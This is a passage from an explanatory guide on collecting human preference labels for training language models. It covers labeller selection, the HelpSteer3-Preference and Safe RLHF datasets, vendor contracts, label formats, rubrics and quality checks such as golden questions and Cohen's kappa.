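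InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to test labellers against the researchers' answers. Safe RLHF's answer key serves the same purpose. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as treating their choices as evidence.

Labellers who judge facts need expertise, while those who judge what people like should either resemble those people or know their views well. An agreement test does harm when the labels are about what people like, because it removes the people whose disagreement the developer is paying to learn about. Human labels also seem to be most valuable on matters of taste, so a developer could easily screen out the judgements that make them worth buying.

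One way to avoid this is to limit the entry test to questions with clear answers, such as pairs in which one answer contains a factual error or breaks a written rule, and leave out matters of taste. Coyne similarly recommends splitting labelling into separate questions and designing the process for each one. InstructGPT didn't do this consistently. Coyne points out that it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which treats them as a source of evidence, although the process was otherwise built to reproduce the researchers' views.

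Representation matters most when a developer wants to claim that the public had a say. Coyne thinks labellers can have the authority to decide for the public only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. Forty freelancers who passed a company's test don't meet that standard, even if their labels are good.

### HelpSteer3-Preference

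*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used two vendors to manage more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. The labellers made 40,476 comparisons, and had to meet special requirements to work on three of the dataset's four parts.

| Part | Comparisons | Vendor | Special requirement | Source of prompts | Most common locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
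| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None | WildChat | US 57%, UK 17%, Canada 11% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | WildChat | US 59%, UK 17%, Canada 10% |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | ShareGPT | US 25%, India 20%, Egypt 15% |
| Other languages | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT | China 13%, South Korea 7%, Taiwan 6% |

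WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. The ShareGPT conversations end in April 2023, and the WildChat ones end a year later. The code part covers 14 programming languages, and the multilingual part covers 13 human languages and is 30% Chinese.

For each prompt, two of 17 models each wrote an answer. Three to five people then judged the pair independently. They could call either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or reject both, but couldn't declare a tie. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues let them search the internet but banned language models, whereas labellers on the Skywork project could use both.

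The team scored the verdicts from −3 to +3 and dropped any pair for which someone had rejected both answers. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The final label was the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number.

After removing the outlying labels and the most disputed pairs, Wang and colleagues measured agreement using weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was between 0.86 and 0.90 in every part. They credit this high agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the cleaning. Because of the removals, these figures can't be compared with the raw agreement in the earlier projects.

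The dataset also came from an unusually large number of labellers. Thousands of people contributed, whereas Anthropic got most of its data from a few dozen at most. If the work was spread evenly, each person supplied only about 20 to 30 of the labels behind the final dataset. With so many labellers, no one person's habits can have much influence on the model, but each person also gets little practice at the task.

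Labellers had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset leaves out much of the advice for which human labels might be most worth paying for instead of AI labels.

### Firm and hedged verdicts

Scale AI's labellers tended to express stronger preferences than Translated's. In all three Scale AI parts, the final labels cluster around −2 and +2, meaning that one answer was "better". The Translated labels cluster around 0, with "slightly better" verdicts in both directions. The spread of the labels, measured by standard deviation, was between 1.9 and 2.1 in the Scale AI parts and 1.7 in the Translated part.

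Wang and colleagues trained their reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a pair labelled 2 counts twice as much as a pair labelled 1. They left out pairs labelled 0. A weak preference label may be more honest than a strong one, but it costs as much to collect and has less effect on training. If a developer mixes data from two vendors, the vendor whose labellers give stronger labels will have more influence on the model, whether or not those labellers had better grounds for being sure.

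Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference. The first is that Scale AI might train its labellers, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements. The second is that the multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, at a time when chatbots were weaker, particularly outside English, so users may have asked simpler questions. If both models can answer a simple question well, "slightly better" is the right verdict. The labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's previous dataset, also cluster around 0, and its prompts came mainly from ShareGPT too.

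The code part complicates this second explanation, because its prompts also came from ShareGPT and Scale AI's labellers still gave firm preferences. This evidence is inconclusive, since choosing between a program that works and one that doesn't is often easier than choosing between two decent paragraphs. The languages and the labellers' countries also differed, and no part of the dataset went to both vendors. A developer who uses two vendors could cheaply check whether their labellers differ by sending both the same few hundred pairs.

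### What four times as many labels bought

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the new data improved a reward model. They trained separate copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different datasets, using the same method. They then measured how often each reward model gave the correct answer the higher score on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
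|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The full new dataset has more than four times as many comparisons as its predecessor, and the reward model trained on it scored 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 higher on JudgeBench. By the 2-point standard that Melikidze and colleagues apply to reward models, either gap could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each dataset, evaluated the model at many points during training, and reported the best version, which makes small differences even less reliable.

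The extra 31,351 comparisons needed between 94,000 and 157,000 labels. At $0.50 per label, the Skywork team's planning assumption, those labels would cost $47,000 to $78,000. Labellers with science degrees or programming experience presumably cost more.

The choice of labels mattered far more than the number. A reward model trained on only the science and mathematics part of the dataset did as well as one trained on all of it, with an eighth of the comparisons. Training on only the other-languages part gave a score 3.9 points higher on RM-Bench than training on the whole dataset. But when Wang and colleagues added that part to the other three, the score fell from 79.9 to 78.5 on RM-Bench and from 73.7 to 68.9 on JudgeBench, even though all the labels came from the same careful project.

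They attribute much of this to style, since the English-language labels reward longer answers more strongly than the others do. A reward model trained on both groups has to fit two different preferences with one set of scores. The code part probably did poorly for a different reason, since its labellers were told to value readable comments and good style, while the benchmarks measure only correctness.

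The mixture worked better for another kind of reward model. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model to write a critique of the answers before scoring them. When trained on all the parts, it scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 81.7 and 72.0 when trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. This time the full dataset gave the best JudgeBench result of any combination they tried. Perhaps a model that reasons first can apply different standards to different kinds of prompts. But it needs more than 100 times as much computing for each judgement, which makes it impractical for most training.

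More labels may still be worth buying despite these results. The predecessor dataset was already carefully made, which left less room for improvement, and neither benchmark tests everything the new labels cover. Reward-model scores were also a poor guide to policy quality here. The English-language reward model scored lower on RM-Bench than the other-languages one but produced better policies. Still, the results are a reason not to place one large, mixed order at the start. A developer can instead buy a few thousand comparisons from each group of labellers, train on each group's labels separately and together, and spend the rest of the budget on whatever improves the policy.

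### Labellers' backgrounds

A labeller's nationality, politics or expertise can affect a model even if every label is careful and sincere. Suppose that 80% of people in group A prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, but only 30% of people in group B do. If group A supplies 70% of the labels, the blunt answer wins 65% of the comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is 0.62 higher than the gentle answer's. If group A supplies only 30%, the blunt answer wins 45% and scores 0.20 lower, so changing the mix of labellers changes which answer the model is trained to prefer.

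Training then exaggerates the difference. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the blunt answer over the gentle one would rise nearly 500 times (e^6.2) with the first mix and fall to about an eighth of their old value with the second. Real training stops well short of that ideal, but it can still make the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of labellers preferred.

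To measure this directly, a developer would give the same pairs to labellers from different backgrounds and train a separate copy of the model on each group's labels. Much of the research examines only the labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies of how people's characteristics affect their judgements of toxicity, sentiment and political ideology, and their preferences between answers. Orlikowski and colleagues themselves trained language models to predict how particular individuals would label a text. According to the summary in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did better after this training than models that saw only the text, but it gained nothing from the demographic information.

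This suggests that people within a demographic group differ a lot, and that recruiting by age or nationality is a crude way to get a range of opinions. The make-up of the pool may still matter, because a reward model learns the average of its labels. A difference between groups can be too small to help predict one person's label but still shift the average of 50,000 labels.

HelpSteer3-Preference offers some indirect evidence about labellers' expertise. Wang and colleagues asked one of their retrained policies for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The policy wrote the tune but also explained the notation, listed software for playing it and added tips on composing. They suspect that labellers without specialist knowledge had taught the reward model to favour answers written for beginners.

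Their own figures only weakly support this. The general and science parts used the same vendor, took their prompts from the same collection and had labellers in almost the same mix of countries. They differed mainly in subject and in whether labellers needed a degree. If non-experts caused the preference for long explanations, it should be weaker among labellers with degrees, but the preferred answers were 10.6% longer than the rejected ones in the science part and 8.7% longer in the general part. The reward models trained on these two parts also scored within 1.3 points of each other on both benchmarks. Science questions may need longer answers, so expertise could still matter, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

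The evidence on nationality is weaker still. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labellers' countries vary along with the language, the vendor and the prompts. Bai and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk's general and international workers did considerably worse work than their qualified US workers, but they relied on spot checks, and their comparison doesn't separate where workers lived from whether they were qualified.

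Of the 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The InstructGPT reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers they hadn't learned from, but those labellers came through the same vendors and may have had similar backgrounds. Neither finding measures how labellers' politics affect a trained model. A developer who is worried about this can ask labellers for voluntary background information, link it to each label through an anonymous identifier, and check whether leaving out one group's labels changes the model's answers.

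### What a vendor contract involves

Most developers will need a vendor for a large order. According to Lambert, skilled labellers are in short supply, so vendors give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract a new customer. Developers need to book specialists in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone the work, because the vendor has already promised those specialists to another customer.

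Lambert's example is a $500,000 contract that runs for six weeks, with a batch of labels each week. The early weeks are for calibration. The developer learns how labellers have understood the instructions, the vendor adjusts, and the developer throws away a larger share of these batches than of later ones. The developer hopes the labels will visibly improve the model by week four or five. If the vendor spreads the work evenly, the developer will have spent about $330,000 by the end of week four, possibly before seeing any benefit.

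The timetable works only if, before the first batch arrives, the developer has a training process that can use new labels immediately and tests that can detect an improvement. Without these, it can't tell the vendor what to change. According to Lambert, teams that try this for the first time without that preparation reach the last weeks with no improvement in their scores, while the labellers are still comparing answers from a model the team no longer trusts. He thinks that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reach a final model. Buying example answers for SFT is less urgent because they don't depend on the current model's output.

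Buyers seem to be getting stricter. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that model companies now calculate the return on each purchase, test what a dataset adds by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be very poor. It also describes vendors moving from simple labels towards expert-written tasks with software environments and detailed grading criteria. A developer who wants ordinary preference pairs may find that the best specialists are busy with this more expensive work.

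Lambert says that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The developer also has to check the labels to catch labellers who cheat. The contract needs careful reading because the default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data or other products of the work openly. This could defeat the purpose of the purchase for the developer of an open-weight model, who therefore needs permission to publish written into the contract before the work starts. NVIDIA released labels from both Scale AI and Translated under a licence that allows commercial use, so at least some vendors will agree to publication.

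## Writing instructions and choosing the form of the label

Before labelling starts, the developer and the vendor agree on written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of priorities and corner cases. In the Skywork project, human labels were little better than AI labels until the labellers had good instructions and tools. The developer also has to decide whether labellers will record a choice, a score, a rewritten answer or marks on the text. Settling both the instructions and the form of the label early helps, because changing either partway through makes new batches hard to combine with old ones.

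### Whose judgement to ask for

Coyne's three roles for labellers affect the wording of the questions as well as the choice of people. Suppose a developer wants to know whether answers are offensive. If the labellers' job is to extend the developer's judgement, the developer should ask which answer best fits company policy, and it can overrule any label it thinks is wrong. If their job is to provide evidence of public opinion, the developer should ask whether most people would find the answer offensive. If they have authority to decide for the public, Coyne suggests asking whether the system should be able to give such an answer at all. The developer then has a reason to follow their verdict even when it disagrees with them.

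Each role also calls for a different way of checking labels and handling disagreement. Coyne's recommendations, with evidence split into two kinds, come to roughly this:

| Labeller's role | Check labels by | When labellers disagree | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | Comparing them with the developer's answers, or with each other | Treat it as error and keep one verdict | Tone and style |
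| Evidence about a fact | Comparing them with each other | Treat it as error and keep one verdict | Medication doses |
| Evidence about a community's views | Neither method | Keep the split | Offensive language |
| Authority to decide | Neither method | Decide what would be fair, perhaps starting from majority rule | Political controversies |

When five labellers split three to two in favour of answer A, it makes sense to go with the majority if the question is one of fact. If each labeller is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. On a matter of taste, the split itself is the useful information. If 60% of people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and keeping every vote trains the reward model towards that gap. Recording only "A wins" for every such pair pushes the scores further apart,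 because the loss on a pair with a single verdict keeps falling as the gap grows.

Wang and colleagues dropped the most disputed pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference because they thought that labellers had either missed something or faced a question that was too subjective. Dropping a pair makes sense if labellers missed something, but dropping the subjective ones removes matters of taste, where human labels seem to be most useful.

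Many instructions leave the labeller's role unclear. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that wording leaves open whose standard applies. Coyne expects some labellers to respond to such wording by guessing at company policy and others by giving their own view, and thinks this may partly explain why labellers so often disagree. That is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to support it. A developer could test it cheaply by giving the same few hundred pairs to two groups with differently worded questions.

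Coyne advises splitting labelling into separate questions, but acknowledges that the developer must then decide how much each quality should count when they conflict. With a single overall question, the labellers make that decision instead, and each may make it differently.

### Comments and style in HelpSteer3's code labels

HelpSteer3-Preference gave labellers unusually specific instructions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two answers, giving most weight to overall helpfulness, followed by correctness and then clarity. They had to weigh mistakes by importance instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should be rated above one that names England and gets both details right.

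Wang and colleagues also asked the labellers of the code part to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed established style guides. The reward model trained on these labels alone did poorly on tests of whether code works. It picked the right answer 65.5% of the time on RM-Bench's code section and 54.8% of the time on JudgeBench's coding section, where guessing would give 50%.

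This reward model had a larger gap between its results on RM-Bench's easy and hard items than any other that Wang and colleagues trained for the study. An item counts as easy if the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and bold text, and as hard if the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting.

| Training data | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard |
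|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5 | 54.8 | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| General only | 63.1 | 59.5 | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Science and mathematics only | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| Other languages only | 66.8 | 59.5 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 63.7 | 54.8 | 91.0 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions caused the poor code scores, since both tests measure only correctness and many of the correct programs in RM-Bench have no comments. A reward model that has learned to give comments high scores will sometimes rate a well-presented program that fails above one that works.

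The labellers' written reasons give this some support. The code labellers mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their reasons, compared with 31.3% for the general labellers. But they also mentioned correctness more often (55.1% against 49.4%).

This explanation is a guess, because nobody collected a second set of labels with instructions to judge correctness alone. The code scores are also weak evidence for it. The model trained on the general labels scored even lower on RM-Bench's code section, although its labellers had no instructions about comments and skipped any task that involved non-trivial code. A model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which left out code prompts, did about as badly on both tests. JudgeBench's coding section also appears to contain only 42 pairs, since every score in it is a multiple of 1/42. If so, the code-only model got 23 right and the science model 28, a difference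 that could easily be due to chance.

The gap between easy and hard items is better evidence. It was 42 points for the code labels, 23 for the general labels and 7 for the other-languages labels. These items also cover chat, safety and mathematics, so the reward model had learned to favour long, formatted answers, and not just for code. In the code part, the preferred answers averaged 19.4% longer than the rejected ones, about twice the difference in the general part. The instructions may have caused this, but so may the prompts or the labellers' own habits.

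The kind of reward model may also explain part of the weakness on code. When trained on the full dataset, the version that writes a critique before scoring reached 75.0 on RM-Bench's code section, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels reached 66.1. The two started from different language models, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that ordinary reward models have trouble checking code even when the labels are good.

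Instructions don't always produce the preference they describe. Labellers for all four parts of the dataset were supposed to ignore length in most cases and slightly favour the shorter answer when two tied, but the answers they preferred were longer in every part. They may have been following the rules, since a longer answer often covers more of what the user asked for, but a reward model learns only from which answers they chose.

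Training then greatly exaggerated the preference. With the reward model trained on the three English-language parts, the policy's average answer on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, grew from about 3,800 characters to 13,100. Its coding score on the benchmark, assigned by an LLM judge, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. With the reward model trained on other languages, answers became slightly shorter and the coding score rose only to 54.7.

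Each of these labels combines two qualities in one verdict, so the model is trained the same way whether a program won because it worked or because it was well presented. A developer who wants readable code might still be happy with the labels, but it would be safer to check correctness by running the code and to ask people only about readability.

### Separate questions for helpfulness and harm

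For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had labellers judge helpfulness and safety separately. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful, in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. If labellers give only one overall judgement, each has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and the label doesn't show how they decided.

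Dai and colleagues had labellers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. The labellers then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also had labellers give a single overall preference between answers from the first round of the project.

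| Question | Agreement between labellers | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which is safer? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Which is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The correction assumes that chance agreement is 50%. The researchers also approved fewer than 80% of the overall labels they inspected, but at least 90% of the separate ones. This is good evidence that separate questions produce more consistent labels, though none of these agreement rates is high.

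Early discussions with the labelling team showed that labellers might struggle to understand "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", meaning separate rankings for helpfulness and harm. The researchers therefore wrote one guide to the harm categories, with examples, and another on how the two rankings differ. They say little about why labellers might struggle, but a likely reason is that people don't normally think of good instructions for a crime as helpful. To rank helpfulness alone, a labeller has to ignore the danger of an answer and put it above a polite refusal.

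The safe-or-unsafe mark also solves a technical problem. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so rankings can show that one answer is more harmful than another but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues trained a "cost model" to score harm, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(c_more − c_less) − log σ(s_more × c_more) − log σ(s_less × c_less)

Here c_more and c_less are the scores of the more and less harmful answers, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. An unsafe answer with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a score of −2 adds 2.13.

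If the cost score has a meaningful zero, training can treat safety as a limit on the average cost. The policy is trained to maximise its average helpfulness score minus λ times its average cost. The weight on safety, λ, rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

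Training on the single overall label made the model clearly more helpful but improved its safety much less than Safe RLHF did. The two approaches differed in training method as well as labels, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the separate questions. The researchers also tried replacing the cost model with a plain classifier of safe and unsafe answers, which improved safety much less efficiently. The harm rankings therefore seem to add information that the safe-or-unsafe marks lack.

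### Choices, scores and rewrites

The form of the label limits what training can learn from it.

| Form | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of two answers | A simple, direct comparison | Gives no reason or strength, and doesn't show whether both answers are bad |
| Graded comparison | How much better one answer is | Labellers use the grades differently |
| Absolute score | A judgement of each answer by itself | Strict and lenient labellers' scores don't match, and ties are common |
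| Rewritten answer | An example of something better | Slow and tiring for the labeller |
| Highlighted passages | The location of each fault | Someone or something still has to fix the answer |

According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons and keep scores as extra information. Many also ask for graded comparisons and then discard the grades. Anthropic's 2022 labellers used an eight-point scale, but the researchers kept only which response was preferred when they trained the reward model. This seems wasteful, because NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference found that weighting each pair by preference strength worked better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

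Grades are only useful if labellers apply them in the same way. The HelpSteer3 instructions based them on the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. Up to one point meant "slightly better", one or two points meant "better", and two or more meant "much better". These ranges overlap, so a labeller could call a one-point difference either "slightly better" or "better". One vendor's labellers can therefore choose stronger grades than another's, as Scale AI's did.

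Absolute scores are convenient because a labeller can score each answer on its own. A developer can then make preference pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, as UltraFeedback did. But if a strict labeller gives one answer a 3 and a lenient labeller gives another a 4, the second answer may not be better. The same person should therefore score both answers in a pair.

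A model can also learn from scores and comparisons together. Wang and colleagues trained their critique-writing reward model to predict both, and penalized it by the sum of its errors. If labellers scored two responses 4 and 2, and the model predicted 5 and 2 with a comparison one step off from theirs, the penalty would be 2.

Rewriting gives the most information per label, but it is demanding and hard to do at scale. A person's rewrite may also be unlike anything the model would produce, which loses some of the benefit of on-policy data. One way to avoid both problems is to have people mark what is wrong and let the model rewrite it.

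### Highlighted passages and stepwise edits

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and used GPT-4.1 to write five difficult requests about each document. One request was to design a staff training programme inspired by a restaurant review. The Llama model wrote two answers to each request.

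In a pilot study, three labellers marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "too wordy" or "misrepresents what the source actually says". Four new labellers then highlighted passages, ticked reasons and chose the better answer in each pair. They marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers, or 4.7 per answer, but only 145 they liked.

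The same Llama model then revised each answer. It fixed one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the whole answer after each fix. An answer with five disliked passages produced a chain of six versions, and each revision formed a preference pair with the version before it.

CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using this material. Four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new requests, and an LLM judge compared 2,898 pairs on 138 requests. They report the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

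| Training | Elo from people | Elo from LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Labellers' choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer against the first edit only | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original answer against the final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

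The full stepwise method's lead of 169 points over ordinary choices means people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. With so few human comparisons, the true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The LLM judge also put the stepwise method ahead, with a much narrower range of 207 to 291 points. The advantage is therefore probably real, but how much people prefer the method's answers is very uncertain.

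SFT on the final rewrites did not help, but training the model to prefer those rewrites to the originals worked well. This fits the delta learning idea that a model can learn more from the difference between two answers than from imitating the better one.

Labellers took only 9% longer per pair when they gave highlights and reasons than when they made a simple choice (455 seconds against 419). They presumably spent most of the time on each pair reading the two long answers, which they have to do either way. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method yields 10.4 training pairs for each pair of answers (one choice plus 4.7 edits to each answer), making it over nine times as fast per training pair. That overstates the gain, because cutting the stepwise pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the score in the human comparison by only 14 Elo points, well within the margin of error. Most of the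 benefit came from having a clearly better answer to learn from, rather than from the number of pairs.

Labellers agreed moderately on which answer was better (a chance-corrected score of 0.47) but hardly ever marked the same passage for the same reason. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that these differences in marking aren't real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault, and that labellers would probably have accepted one another's marks. The researchers could have checked this by showing labellers each other's highlights and asking whether they agreed.

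A more important gap is that the experiment never had the Llama model revise its answers without human highlights, or with highlights from another language model. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the labellers and how much from giving the model several chances to revise. The researchers mention AI-written feedback as something they haven't tried, and it would be the first thing for a developer to test when deciding whether to pay people for highlights.

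Ordinary DPO sometimes failed badly when trained on stepwise edits. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of two answers, so when they are nearly identical, training can widen the gap in probability while making both less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues instead used APO-down, a related loss designed for closely matched pairs. They also warn that a half-edited answer may be worse than the original if its style becomes inconsistent. Training on the original and the final rewrite avoids half-edited answers and did nearly as well.

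### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular request. An AI judge can apply it to any number of answers. Interest in rubrics comes from the success of training on code, where a program can check the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good one should contain.

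*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), describes this work using interviews with more than 30 workers. Some write a realistic request, an ideal answer and a rubric, which lists in detail what makes the answer ideal. Others grade the rubrics or use them to judge a chatbot's answers. Developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models can't yet do, so the experts must also find a request that the model fails at.

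A simple way to turn a rubric into a reward is to give each criterion a weight and add up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Suppose a rubric for a report on whether a mining company should build data centres gives 5 points for estimating the power supply, 3 for naming the main competitors and 2 for a clear recommendation. A report that estimates the power supply and makes a clear recommendation, but doesn't name the main competitors, would score 7 out of 10. Unlike an overall preference, the points for each criterion show which part is missing.

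Rubrics are expensive. The ifeng article mentions writing work that starts at $45 an hour and a retail specialist whose time limit per task fell from 8 hours to 3.5. At that wage, a task would cost about $160 to $360, hundreds of times as much as a Skywork preference label. But a rubric can score new answers in every round, while a preference label covers only two answers, which go out of date as the policy improves. A rubric can become less useful, though, once the model meets most of its criteria.

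The result also depends on how the judge interprets the criteria. Coyne makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against written principles. The principles express the designers' views, but the model interprets them using what it learned from its training text. An expert's rubric can be more specific than a general principle, which leaves less to interpretation, but a judge still has to recognise whether, for example, an estimate of the power supply is good.

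Wang and colleagues' critique-writing reward model shows how much the judge's ability can matter. Its instructions contained one general list of criteria, including accuracy, clarity, relevance and level of detail, with a description of each score from 1 to 5. They trained two versions of it from different open-weight models, using all of HelpSteer3-Preference:

| Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
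|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a reasoning model | 82.7 | 75.1 |

The first version was barely better than guessing on JudgeBench, even though it used the same criteria and labels as the second and started from a larger model. Averaging 32 judgements from the reasoning version raised its scores further, to 84.0 and 78.6. A developer should therefore test the judge on some expert-graded answers before ordering many more rubrics. These scores measure how well a judge picks the better answer using a general list of criteria, so they don't show how much a policy would gain from training on rubrics that experts wrote for each task.

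## Checking the quality of labels

Even with clear instructions, labellers get tired, misread answers and sometimes cheat. This causes label noise, meaning labels that differ from those a careful labeller following the instructions would give. Noise is hard to spot because careful labellers also disagree about many pairs of answers. Developers and vendors use several checks, each of which misses some kinds of bad label.

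### Test questions with known answers

A developer can mix pairs whose correct label is known, often called golden questions, into the normal work and see which labellers get them wrong. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have a clear correct label and look like all the others. They find candidates with a reward model, measuring its certainty as 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that one answer beats the other under the Bradley–Terry formula. Certainty is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.9 when p is 0.95. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched more than 90% of the recorded labels among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. People can then check the candidates. A developer needs a few dozen to a hundred questions, since a smaller set is easier for labellers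 to game.

The researchers tried this on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. Each person picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants got ordinary golden questions as their tests. The others saw the same two pairs with an extra line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

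| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both tests right | Accuracy, at least one test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of test identified people who did worse on the rest of the work. Golden questions separated the groups by 11 points and attention checks by 7, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference between the two kinds of test could easily be due to chance. One attention check was also a poor test, because it told people to select an answer full of ways to humiliate a former partner, and anyone who ignored the instruction and picked the safer answer failed.

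Golden questions are easy by design, so a labeller can pass them and still choose the longer answer whenever a pair is difficult. A labeller who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice would probably pass too, because pairs that are easy for a reward model are unlikely to be hard for a chatbot. Developers worried about this could have people write some harder test pairs, such as a fluent answer with a factual error and a plain, correct one.

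### Showing a labeller the same pair twice

Another check needs no known answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest giving labellers some pairs a second time and counting how often their two labels match. In their model, a labeller pays attention to a share η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. Then

chance of a match = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, someone who always pays attention matches their earlier label 95% of the time, and someone who pays attention to half the pairs matches it 72.5% of the time. About 25 repeated pairs are enough to tell these two people apart with roughly a 5% risk of error in each direction.

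Having a labeller compare the same two answers twice takes little extra work, but it detects only random choices. Swapping the order of the answers the second time also exposes labellers who always pick the one on the left, but not those who consistently judge the content badly, such as by always preferring the longer answer.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When several people label the same pairs, the simplest measure is how often two of them agree. But two people who flip coins on a two-way choice will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

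κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If each person uses two labels equally often, p_e is 0.5, so 70% agreement gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

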